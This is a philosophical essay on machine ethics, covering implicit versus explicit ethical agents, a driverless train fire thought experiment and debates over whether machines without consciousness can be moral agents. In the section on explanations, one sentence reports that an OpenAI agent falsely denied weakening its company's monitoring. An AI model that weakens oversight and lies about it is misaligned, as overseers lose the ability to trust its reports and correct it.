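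An unattended train is better described as having operational morality than functional morality, because its engineers have listed nearly everything that can happen to it and people made all the judgments about safety before it left the depot. It runs as independently as an autopilot, which suggests functional morality, but that independence is a measure of how long it can run without help.

AI agents are the hardest systems to classify as implicit or explicit ethical agents. An agent asked to collect unpaid invoices may decline to threaten a widow and explain why that would be cruel. This could be explicit ethical agency, or training may have given the agent a fixed tendency to avoid such threats, like a cash machine's tendency not to overpay, and the explanation may be just more generated text. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference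 between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

### The border between implicit and explicit agents

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) tried to distinguish the two kinds of agent more precisely. An implicit agent meets an ethical expectation because it cannot violate it, whereas an explicit agent can, and people rely on its own reasoning to prevent that. An explicit agent may even break a rule to serve the rule's purpose, like a car that breaks a traffic rule to greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident.

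On this view, doing arithmetic with moral quantities isn't enough for moral decision-making. A calculator maximises correct sums, but that doesn't make it a utilitarian, someone who believes in doing whatever produces the most good. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say the same of a machine that is given numbers for possible outcomes and calculates which action scores best. A person who is bad at arithmetic and always picks the wrong action may still be an explicit utilitarian, because she is trying to apply the principle.

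Some robot builders use a weaker standard for calling a robot ethical. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of each action, and credits the robot with consequentialist ethics. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would presumably ask who decided which consequences count as bad. If the builders did, the robot predicts outcomes by itself but uses the builders' values to judge them.

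They have two objections to Moor. He never made clear what he meant by "ethical", which they define as meeting a particular set of human expectations. He also made the distinction depend on a machine's internal logic, which in complex systems is very hard to inspect. They want a test that an outside observer can apply, and they propose two conditions for calling a machine explicitly ethical in a given situation:

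1. The theory that best predicts its behaviour, even if only partly, picks out some of its options as ethical.
2. Nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those options.

A robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and stairs illustrates the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents. The robot is an implicit agent if its manufacturer can prove that it will never push the toddler down the stairs. It is an explicit agent if it might push a toddler but generally avoids doing so, and ethical considerations predict this behavior better than anything else does. If nobody can find any pattern in how it treats toddlers, it is neither.

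The formal version uses sets. Let *A* be all the machine's options in a situation, *E* the options that people consider permissible, *M* the options that the machine treats as permissible, and *D* the options that would show that the machine is defective. No permissible option is a defect, so *E* and *D* don't overlap. An implicit agent satisfies

M ⊆ E and A \ M = D

In words, it treats only permissible options as permissible, and if it ever did anything else, it would be broken. The options in *M* must also be ethically equivalent, so that the machine never has to choose between better and worse. An explicit agent has to group its options in a way that matches the ethical differences between them, and it must also satisfy

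(A \ E) \ D ≠ ∅

which means that it could do something wrong without being broken. No machine can be both in the same situation. Everything wrong lies outside *E*, so for an implicit agent it also lies outside *M* and counts as a defect, which leaves no wrong option of the kind that an explicit agent must have. This contradicts Moor's suggestion that the difference may be one of degree, though only partly, because a machine could be implicit in one situation and explicit in another.

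The second condition is the weak one, because it treats unpredictability as a sign of autonomy. If a nurse is so kind that her colleagues are certain she would never hurt a patient, her predictability doesn't make her less of a moral agent. Under this test, a floor cleaner would also stop being an explicit agent once a mathematician proved it safe, even though nothing inside it had changed. The condition may work for assigning legal liability, where it matters what a manufacturer can promise, but it doesn't show whether a machine is making moral judgments.

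Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are more convincing about explanations. Moor thought the best evidence of a robot's ethical competence would be its ability to justify its decisions persuasively. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reply that several ethical theories can recommend the same action for different reasons, and that a machine might produce good justifications unrelated to what caused its behaviour. This worry is no longer hypothetical, because an OpenAI agent has falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring.

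### A fire in a tunnel

A machine's behaviour may reveal little about whose judgment produced it. Suppose, for example, that an unattended metro train catches fire between stations. Continuing to the next station is usually better than stopping, because passengers can leave by a lit platform and firefighters can reach them. But stations can be dangerous too. In Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, a second train pulled into a station where one was already burning, the fire spread to it, and 192 people died.

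Consider the train under three possible designs. A rule-following train always runs on to the next station. It makes no choice, since whoever wrote the rule had already judged that stations are safer than tunnels.

The calculating train works out the expected harm of each option from a table that its designers supplied. The numbers here are invented. Running on does 2 units of harm if the next station is clear and 200 if it is full of smoke, and stopping in the tunnel does 30 either way. If *p* is the probability that the station is full of smoke, the expected harm of running on is

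2(1 − p) + 200p = 2 + 198p

The expected harm of running on is less than 30 as long as *p* is below about 14%. If the smoke detectors at the station are quiet and *p* is one in a thousand, the train runs on. If they go off and *p* rises to 90%, the expected harm is about 180, so the train stops.

The calculating train does better than the rule-following one in a smoky station, and a passenger might think it had considered the danger. But its designers decided how bad each outcome is. If they had set the harm of stopping at 190 instead of 30, the train would have carried everyone into the smoke. The train chose only the means, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would still call it an implicit agent.

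Now suppose the next station is free of smoke but closed for rebuilding, with its exits boarded up, and the train will pass an escape shaft before reaching it. The designers' table has no entry for this situation. The calculating train finds no smoke at the station and continues toward it.

A train capable of moral judgment has the rule to keep running to the next station during a fire, but it can also reason from the rule's purpose, which is to get passengers into the open air quickly. It infers from a maintenance notice that passengers would be trapped at that station, although nobody had linked the notice to fires, so it stops at the shaft, where they can get out.

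| Design | Station full of smoke | Station boarded up | Who judged what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following train | Runs on | Runs on | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Calculating train | Stops | Runs on | Whoever filled in the table |
| Judging train | Stops | Stops at the shaft | The machine, using a purpose that people gave it |

Only the judging train can detect that a rule does not fit the case, but it has not chosen its goal, and its conduct doesn't show whether it stops because the passengers matter or because it has learned to satisfy the purposes behind rules. It is also the only one that could reason its way to breaking a good rule. If the maintenance notice is a year old, the train may strand several hundred people in a tunnel when a usable station is two minutes away.

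The Office of Rail and Road's guidance for unattended trains in Britain uses none of these designs. A fire alarm on the train must alert the controllers, who decide how to respond to serious faults. The guidance doesn't specify where a burning train should stop, but the operator must have a plan for prompt evacuation that would work anywhere on the line and be at least as effective as having staff on board.

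The guidance does forbid an unattended train from entering a station or tunnel with a known fire unless an authorised person allows it. That person must first record the suspected cause, that the fire poses no risk to the train and its passengers, and that it is safe to continue past the fire or through the smoke. The rule makes sense when the train itself is not on fire, but for a burning train, waiting outside a smoky station while someone completes the record could be the worst choice. Even a careful rule may not fit every case, so the regulator relies on a person who can make exceptions.

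### Bounded morality

The calculating train has what Allen and colleagues called "bounded morality" in 2006. They expected many engineers to treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. A constraint might be specific, such as obeying posted speed limits, or abstract, such as never harming a human being. It might be hard, so the program may never violate it, or soft, so the program may stretch it to achieve something else. With the right constraints and the right formulas for settling conflicts, a machine would behave inoffensively as long as every situation it met fitted the constraints its designers had predicted.

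A machine sets aside a soft constraint only when other factors outweigh it, and designers have fixed the weights. This can look like the ability to see that a rule doesn't fit, but it doesn't require that ability. The calculating train, for example, gives up the advantages of a station once the probability of smoke passes 14%. A boarded-up exit won't change that threshold unless the designers accounted for it.

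The boundary therefore depends on what the designers foresaw, and a faster computer or a better sensor does not change it. This is less of a problem for trains, because people control the surroundings in which trains run. Fisher and colleagues mention another traditional safeguard, giving a machine little power to affect anything, as with robotic floor cleaners. Neither safeguard suits a driverless car or an AI agent with an email account, which work in open settings.

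A machine with bounded morality can still be safe in an open setting if it detects when it has reached the boundary and alerts a person. But detecting the boundary takes some of the ability that the machine lacks. Yale Scientific reports that Wallach sees this as one of the two main obstacles to moral machines: how can a system recognize that it is in a morally significant situation, or that it has enough of the relevant information? Stopping at every alarm, as driverless trains do, would not help here, because the calculating train would classify the boarded-up station as an ordinary one and no alarm would go off.

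Dyrkolbotn and colleagues point out that regulators could require implicit agents everywhere, but only through drastic measures such as tight control of machine learning. They think it is too late for that. They may be right about software in general, but a regulator can still require implicit agents for a particular job, as railways have done.

### Must an autonomous machine be ethical?

The argument so far suggests that a machine could become more autonomous without becoming any more moral. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, deny this for autonomy in the philosophers' sense. They agree that a machine may be independent of human control and still be dangerous, like a care robot that cooks its owner's cat for dinner. But they argue that a machine with real self-government could not act unethically:

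1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Therefore an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The first premise rests on the idea that an action has two explanations. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only biological causes. When a person holds her breath to stop the hiccups, her brain causes the action too, but she also has a reason, which is that people say it works. Hooker and Kim don't fully defend this view. If it is right, a machine could be autonomous even though its circuits determine what it does.

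The second premise allows for bad reasons. A driver who avoids a safe bridge because she once had an accident there may be irrational, but her nervousness makes her choice understandable.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Hooker and Kim start from the claim that if certain reasons justify my action, they justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. From this they derive a generalization principle, which requires that I can rationally believe my reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting as I do. Suppose I lie because it is convenient to deceive people. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, so my reason is inconsistent with everyone acting on it. The principle allows some lies. The office workers who told the police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was lied to avoid revealing the hiding place, and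 the lie would still serve that purpose if everyone in their position lied and the police stopped believing them.

They derive respect for other people's autonomy in a similar way. If my reasons justify interfering with your plans, the same reasons would justify your interfering with mine. I would then endorse the defeat of my own decision, which they regard as a contradiction. A robot may still pull someone out of the path of an unseen car, because the person meant to cross only if the road was clear.

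The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but "coherent" seems to change its meaning between the second and the third. Suppose a man oversleeps and, to avoid a row, tells his boss that his train was late. His reason explains the lie, so it is coherent in the sense the second premise needs. It fails only the much stricter test of whether it would still work if everyone acted on it, which an explanation doesn't need to pass.

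Hooker and Kim say that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency, so they could insist that the man's reason does not explain his lie. But then the lie is more like a hiccup than an action, and it is hard to see why his boss should blame him for it. Henry Sidgwick made much the same complaint about Kant in 1888. A theory of moral agents should allow for agents who do wrong and are responsible for it.

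The step from coherence to ethics has its own problem, because a person can accept that other people's reasons are as good as his own without deciding that they should succeed. A chess player can accept that her opponent is justified in trying to beat her without wanting him to win. Similarly, a selfish person can accept that everyone else is justified in being selfish and still do his best to stop them.

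A coherent agent could also be much worse than selfish. Suppose a fanatic believes that humanity should die out and kills people for that reason. If everyone who shared his belief did the same, his purpose would be achieved sooner, so he passes the generalization test. The principle of respecting autonomy is supposed to stop him, because others could have the same reason to kill him. But he may be willing to die when his turn comes, and he can include that exception in his plans. His reasoning is then monstrous even though it contains no contradiction.

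So the argument gives no assurance that a self-governing machine would be safe, and even less about the machines now in use. Hooker and Kim say that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it, and that a truly autonomous machine would have to produce reasons and test them. A driverless taxi that needs less help from remote staff than it did last year has become more independent, but on their account that doesn't make it more ethical.

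Hooker and Kim's tests are more useful when designers apply them to their own rules, as the two recommend for machines that are not yet autonomous. Suppose a designer wants a self-driving ambulance to use its siren on non-emergency trips to save time. She writes a separate instruction for every pair of addresses and every hour of the day. Each instruction would pass the generalization test because it would apply so rarely that other drivers would hardly notice. But her real reason in every case is to save time, and if all ambulances used their sirens for that reason, drivers would stop making way for them.

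## What a machine would need to be a moral agent

A train that stops at an escape shaft because it can tell that the next station is boarded up has used a rule's purpose to judge a new situation, but it may still not be a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about what else it would need. Their accounts range from one under which some spam filters would qualify to ones that require feelings.

### Moral agents without minds

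Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other. It must be autonomous, which for them means only that it can change its own state without anything outside prompting it. It must also be adaptable, meaning that experience can change the rules by which it changes state. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains that something meeting all three conditions can learn its own way of operating. Floridi and Sanders consider such an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. It needs no free will, feelings or mental states, and they call this "mind-less morality".

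A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections could meet all three conditions. It sorts messages as they arrive, then retrains itself overnight, when no messages are coming in, and changes its rules. But whether it counts as an agent depends on the level of description. The user sees the filter's rules change, while an engineer reading the code sees one fixed procedure for adjusting numbers, so at her level of description the filter hasn't adapted.

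Floridi and Sanders judge such an agent by a threshold on something an observer can measure. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If a spam filter must never delete a letter from a hospital, then a filter that deletes one is evil by this standard.

They soften this by separating accountability from responsibility, a distinction that *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes as new at the time. An agent is accountable for a good or bad action if it is the source of that action. To be responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states, such as meaning to do harm. The filter is accountable for the lost letter, but we need not consider it guilty.

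Critics complain that this changes the meaning of "moral agent". Brey (2014) notes that philosophers have traditionally used the term for beings that know right from wrong, choose freely and are responsible for what they do. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that a tornado also operates without human help. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tornado doesn't learn and so fails the third condition. Her main objection, which is better, is that calling someone a moral agent just means that they are responsible for their moral actions.

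Floridi and Sanders reply that this confuses identifying a moral agent with evaluating it. They want to complement the traditional approach, and they admit that theirs makes the class of moral agents much larger. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) includes a similar defence, that technical definitions like theirs may be too broad for philosophy but suit the job of building machines. This is reasonable, since people who monitor harmful software can't put off that work until there is a theory of mind. But the question was whether it makes sense to blame the filter when a patient misses an operation because of it, and this account doesn't answer that.

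### Four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses a much stricter standard. Semler imagines computer scientists hiring philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated ability except consciousness. The robot would need at least four capacities.

The robot must be able to act. A tree grows leaves, but growing them is not an action. On the standard theory, which Semler adopts, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Suppose a waiter wants to spill soup on a rude customer, and the thought unsettles him so much that his hands shake and he spills it. His desire caused the spill, but not in the right way, so the spill was not an intentional action.

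The robot must also have moral concepts, such as wrongness, pain and equality. Toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack these concepts. Having a concept means being able to use it accurately, including in new combinations. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. To have moral concepts, the robot must at least be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones. School rules forbid both wearing pyjamas and hitting classmates, but hitting would be wrong even if the school allowed it.

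The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which has three parts. Semler's example is Aleks, who can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. Aleks must notice the possible injury, count it as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. People can fail at any of these. Somebody who can't read faces may not notice that another person is in pain, even though he knows that pain matters. A callous person notices the pain but gives it no weight. A kleptomaniac understands why she shouldn't steal a necklace but can't stop herself.

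Finally, the robot needs moral understanding, a grasp of why actions are right or wrong. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities this involves. Somebody who understands why lying is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose a planning officer refuses cash from developers because his handbook forbids it, but sees no problem when one offers his daughter a job instead. He follows the handbook without understanding why bribes are wrong.

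Some philosophers set a higher standard. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor have written that a moral agent understands the fabric of moral life in a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense". Semler doubts that most people do, and it would be odd to hold robots to a standard that most people don't meet.

### The argument from consciousness

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as the pain of burning your hand on a stove. Semler separates this from access consciousness, the availability of information to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. A moral agent certainly needs access consciousness. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that works exactly like a person but has no experiences, so it has only access consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling any pain.

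Several writers argue that a machine without experiences cannot be a moral agent. Their arguments share a form:

1. Moral agency requires a certain capacity.
2. Nothing can have that capacity without phenomenal consciousness.
3. Machines do not have phenomenal consciousness.
4. Therefore machines are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she can't prove the third premise, just as she can't prove that rocks feel nothing. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms can feel. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and writers have different capacities in mind.

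In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) treats accountability as central to moral agency. He thinks a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. He argues that both conditions presuppose consciousness, though neither mentions it, because praise and censure are rational responses only to a being that can feel states such as pride and shame. On this view, whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious.

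Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that a robot could exercise moral judgment only if somebody could write it down as a complete set of rules, which many philosophers think is impossible. John McDowell argued in 1979 that even a very subtle code would sometimes give answers that seem plainly wrong to anyone who applied it mechanically. People make moral judgments without such a code, perhaps because they have practical wisdom or are conscious. Purves and colleagues don't say which, since they think a programmed robot could have neither.

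The philosopher John Danaher, who reconstructs this argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), doubts both steps. He isn't sure that morality is impossible to codify. A robot also might not need a code, because machine learning lets a program infer its own principles from many cases. That reply is stronger now because today's AI agents run on models that learned from examples. A trained network still follows rules in the sense that it multiplies numbers as instructed, but nobody could read those rules as a moral code. Semler adds that a problem with codification would be about how people program machines and would have nothing to do with consciousness.

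Véliz argues most directly that a moral agent must be able to feel. She imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, but never feel guilt, empathy or pain. Suppose one is standing on your foot and steps off when you tell it that this hurts. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has no idea what hurting is. Similarly, a robot that carries a woman's shopping has no desires, so it doesn't want to relieve her aching arms and is only following an instruction. People test a possible action by imagining how it would feel to those it affects, which Véliz calls an "internal moral lab". A machine without feelings would have only a list of values with a numerical weight for each.

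Véliz also thinks such a machine would eventually go wrong. A programmer who wants it to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but vaccinating children makes them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine is still following a substitute for morality, and the next unfamiliar case may need another exception. She therefore merges two of James Moor's categories, because she thinks nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without also being a full one.

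### Semler's answers

Semler goes through the four capacities and argues that none of them requires experience. Action comes first. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and because of this belief she packs her passport, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are harder, because wanting something often does have a feel. But Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any pang of longing. On a popular theory that goes back to Hume, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. (Véliz also appeals to Hume, for the claim that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally.)

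Semler argues that a machine could have moral concepts without experience, even the concept of pain. People have a third-person concept of pain, which they use whenever somebody else is hurt. A machine could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels, which it would not need to work out its obligations.

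Véliz thinks an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler agrees that people often do, and that empathy makes them better and quicker at noticing what matters. But feelings also mislead people, and sometimes the right decision goes against what they feel. If we learned that a woman had made a long series of good moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would hardly conclude that she had been ignoring moral reasons.

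Understanding is the hardest case. Semler points out that people understand why many experiences they have never had are important. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but people can understand why it would be wrong to hurt one. Véliz's answer is that a man can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because he has felt some pain himself.

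Semler replies that having felt sad doesn't allow somebody to understand depression, so personal experience isn't what makes understanding possible. That doesn't follow, because ordinary sadness may be a poor guide to depression and still be better than nothing. Semler's examples also all involve conscious people who lack one particular experience, not something that has never felt anything. Semler acknowledges that no such being with moral understanding exists and that the argument is somewhat speculative. The argument's more modest conclusion is that Véliz's side must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

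A machine might understand morality without caring about it. Semler answers that people do some things because they are right, whatever they feel, and that Kant considered this the essence of morality. A machine without experiences could still want people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

Semler and Véliz disagree most about whether a machine could care about others. Suppose a state inside a machine leads it to help people, shapes all its plans, and keeps working when nobody is watching. Semler would call this state a desire for others to be well off, and Véliz would call it an item on a list. They could agree about everything the machine does and would do and still disagree about whether it cares. Semler is convincing on action and concepts, but neither philosopher settles whether caring is only a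 matter of what a state does, which remains an open question.

Psychopaths may help test whether intelligence is enough for moral agency, because they can be highly intelligent and reason about morality while lacking guilt and empathy. Véliz agrees with Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents, which would mean that intelligence isn't enough. Semler suggests that they may be bad moral agents, or that other problems with governing themselves explain their behaviour. The evidence fits either view. Because psychopaths are conscious, their case could show at most that moral agency needs moral emotions, not that it needs consciousness.

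Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, considers the epistemic challenge, which holds that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because people routinely recognise moral agents without checking whether they are conscious. The obvious reply is that people do know that other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the challenge to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. The restricted version still seems insufficient, because a condition can be necessary even if nobody can check it. People recognised gold for thousands of years without knowing that its atoms have 79 protons, but nothing is gold without them.

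### Freedom and self-government

Himma's other requirement, free choice, rules out behaviour that something else directly causes. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry and he hits someone, he hasn't freely chosen to do it. Many philosophers think that people are free even though their actions have causes, as long as those causes work through their own reasoning. On that view, a machine isn't excluded just because its program and inputs cause whatever it does, and freedom adds little to the control that Semler already requires. Anyone who thinks that a free choice must have no prior cause can deny that machines are free, but then has to explain how people can be free.

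Self-government requires more than control, because it includes having a say over one's own goals. Véliz considers eight meanings of "autonomy" and finds most of them irrelevant to moral agency. An enslaved person has little independence, for example, but can still do wrong. The relevant meaning is the ability to govern oneself by responding to reasons, which she thinks algorithms lack. Some algorithms look for people in poor districts who might enrol at expensive, low-quality colleges, but none of them questions whether this is right and chooses a more honest task instead.

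Véliz rejects the suggestion that these programs are just not intelligent enough, since a chess program that objected to chess could at least switch itself off in protest, however few other skills it had. To the objection that humans are programmed too, she replies that an algorithm has no feelings to help it revise its programming, whereas a woman with a religious upbringing may change her life because she feels dissatisfied with it. But a machine could presumably notice that two of its goals conflict and revise one without feeling anything. Whether that would count as dissatisfaction is the same question as the earlier one about caring.

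Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building a self-governing machine would be wrong even if engineers knew how. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free, and a free agent is able to act wrongly. Tonkens thinks that people who work on machine ethics want a robot that can only act ethically. A military robot of this kind couldn't hold its fire after a sound order to shoot. So the robot they want wouldn't be a moral agent in Kant's sense.

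Tonkens argues that developers who build a Kantian agent break Kant's own rule, because they create a rational being merely as a means to their purposes and not also as an end in itself. They would also owe the agent respect and rights like those of a person, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant.

White responds to the second half of the dilemma by comparing engineers to parents, and argues that morality requires people to create fully autonomous machines. The comparison better supports a weaker claim, that creating them can be permissible. People often have children partly because they want help on the farm or company in old age. Kant's rule forbids treating someone *merely* as a means, so this is allowed as long as the parents also treat the children as people whose own lives matter. A company could in principle treat a Kantian agent it built the same way, though it could hardly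 sell the agent afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, propose rules for designing any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being.

Tonkens's argument is a reason not to build a self-governing machine, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. It also depends on people owing the machine something. Kant based dignity on rational will, so a Kantian machine would have dignity even if it felt nothing. Semler mentions the opposite possibility, that a machine without experiences could be a moral agent but not a moral patient, meaning it would have duties to people who owed it none in return.

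### Blame and punishment

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who could be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He ruled out the weapon itself because he thought that nothing can be responsible unless it can be punished, and that nothing can be punished unless it can suffer. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call his wider argument the most important one against such weapons, though they deny that responsibility is the crucial question. Véliz agrees with Sparrow about punishment. She says that locking a robot in a cell might make a good show, but that losing freedom punishes only a being that values it.

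She is probably right about the cell, but it doesn't follow that the robot can't be guilty. Suppose a man poisons his business partner and then falls into a permanent coma. Nobody can make him suffer now, but he is still a murderer. Sparrow could reply that the man was able to suffer when he did it. But then he would have to explain why guilt requires the ability to suffer if it doesn't require any actual suffering.

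Semler separates the judgment that somebody is to blame from what people do about it. A machine that helped a stranger because helping was right may deserve praise even if it can't be happy, though the praise would be wasted if its purpose were to make the machine happy. Likewise, a philosophical zombie that hurt somebody could explain why doing so was wrong and offer compensation. Semler concedes that this won't persuade everyone. Some philosophers think responsibility is largely a matter of emotions such as resentment and remorse, so in their view something that can't feel remorse can't fully take part in the practice of holding one another responsible.

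Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are also responsible for them. Older children may be an example of the first kind, since people sometimes say that a child did something wrong without thinking she was really to blame. A machine might reach the first stage and never the second, in which case it could act wrongly without being responsible.

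The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are certain to make mistakes and so must respond appropriately when people blame them. A soldier who shouts at a robot for mistaking a farmer for a fighter is giving it information it needs. This is a good reason to build robots that understand blame and learn from it, but a robot could do both without deserving blame.

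### Whose judgment is it?

A machine's origin may also matter. Gudmunsen thinks that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. According to Gudmunsen, artificial systems can in principle respond to moral reasons, but traditional ones can't do so while also being autonomous. The more carefully a designer ensures that a machine gives the right moral answers, the more those answers seem to be the designer's rather than the machine's.

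Suppose two nurses each report a surgeon for operating drunk. They give the same reasons, and neither would have reported a sober surgeon. One grew up in the ordinary way, while the other was made in a laboratory last month, with memories and values that an engineer chose so that she would report drunk surgeons. Some philosophers think responsibility depends only on what an agent is like now, so the nurses deserve equal credit. Others think it also depends on how the agent came to be that way, and they would give at least some of the second nurse's credit to the engineer.

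Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally aren't autonomous and so can't be responsible, though some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. One objection is that parents and teachers also try to give children good values. One difference is that they have much less control over the result, since children meet other people, read other books and often reject what their parents taught them. If that is the difference that matters, a designer disqualifies a machine only by settling its conduct in advance and leaving it no way to revise its values. Developers who train a neural network choose the examples and the rewards but can't fully predict what it will learn, so they have less control than a designer who settles a machine's conduct in advance, but more than a parent.

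Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial moral agents evolve, as humans did, in simulated worlds where nobody writes their values. But somebody has to build the world and decide what survives in it. An engineer who breeds programs and keeps only the honest ones has chosen honesty as surely as one who writes it in. Evolution helps only if the engineer doesn't select for particular values, and then there is less assurance that the values will be good.

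Deference raises a similar problem. A machine that put every moral question to a panel of experts and did whatever they recommended might behave very well. Gudmunsen argues that a machine that relies on moral deference is not responsible for what it does, even if it responds to moral reasons. It resembles a man who asks his priest about everything and visits a sick neighbour when the priest tells him to, but couldn't say why the visit matters or work out that he should also visit the widow across the road. By Hills's tests, he does the right thing without understanding why it is right.

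Everyone defers sometimes, though, so some deference must be compatible with moral agency. A doctor who asks a hospital ethics committee about an unusual case is still a moral agent, because she decided that the case was unusual, has reasons for trusting the committee, and would refuse if it told her to experiment on a patient without consent. Deference becomes a problem when the agent has no judgment of its own to set against the authority's. The machine with the panel could show judgment of its own if it would reject a monstrous recommendation. But if its designers gave it a list of recommendations to reject, it would be deferring to the designers as well as to the panel.

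### What each view implies for machines

Apart from Floridi and Sanders, these writers mostly agree that a moral agent must be able to act on moral reasons, which takes some grasp of right and wrong. None of them thinks intelligence or working unsupervised is enough. They disagree about whether the agent must feel anything, whether it must be able to suffer punishment, what kind of freedom it needs, and whether its origin matters.

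| View | What a machine needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and the power to do good or evil | Some ordinary learning software qualifies, without being responsible |
| Semler | Action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and understanding | A machine could qualify without feeling anything |
| Himma and Véliz | Consciousness as well as the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons | Better reasoning alone will never be enough |
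| Purves and colleagues | Moral judgment that no set of rules can capture | A programmed robot can't qualify, though one that learns might escape the argument |
| Sparrow | The ability to suffer punishment | A machine that can't suffer can't be responsible |
| Tonkens's reading of Kant | Reason, and the freedom to act wrongly | A perfectly obedient machine can't qualify, and building one that could would be wrong |
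| Gudmunsen | Intentional states, responsiveness to moral reasons, and values that are its own | Most designed or deferring machines fail, but evolved ones might succeed |

These views also differ on what evidence could settle the matter. If Semler is right, researchers could make progress by testing whether a machine applies moral concepts to new cases, changes its conduct when the reasons change, and can explain why. On Véliz's view, a machine could pass all these tests without being a moral agent, because a moral zombie would pass them too.

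## How far present AI systems meet those requirements

Researchers can test for some of these capacities, and since 2025 they have tested language models for several. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what produces a machine's moral conduct, because it might give a good answer by following a rule, copying people's judgments or responding to a reason.

### Rules, examples and a mixture of both

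Engineers have tried to build moral conduct into machines in three ways. A top-down machine applies principles its designers wrote. A bottom-up machine learns from examples or experience. A hybrid starts with some principles and learns how to apply them.

The best-known top-down machine dates from 2014, when Alan Winfield's team in Bristol tested a small wheeled robot with a consequence engine, the kind of internal simulation that Robohub describes. Other robots represented people, and a marked patch of floor represented a hole. Before each move, the robot simulated its possible actions, predicted where it and the "person" would end up, and scored the results. If the "person" was heading for the hole, a rule put that person's safety above the robot's own task, so the robot drove across and blocked the way.

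The robot succeeded when one person was heading towards the hole. The team then ran 33 trials with two people heading towards it at once. In 14 of them, the robot switched between the two for so long that both fell in. It kept recalculating, its rule did not favour either person, and it had no instruction to finish a rescue it had begun.

Allen and colleagues had warned in 2006 that ethical theories often conflict or recommend nothing, and that nobody can compute all the consequences of an action because they never end. Winfield's robot avoided the second problem by considering little besides who would fall into a hole. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics and all in laboratories. (They use "top-down" and "bottom-up" the other way round.)

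The Allen Institute for AI took the bottom-up approach with Delphi, released in 2021. The developers trained a language model on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations, such as ignoring a friend's phone call, and gave it no list of principles. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, Delphi's answer was that he should. When he raised the number to 101, its answer was that he should not. Training on many individual judgments had not given Delphi a principle that would make its answers to these two questions consistent.

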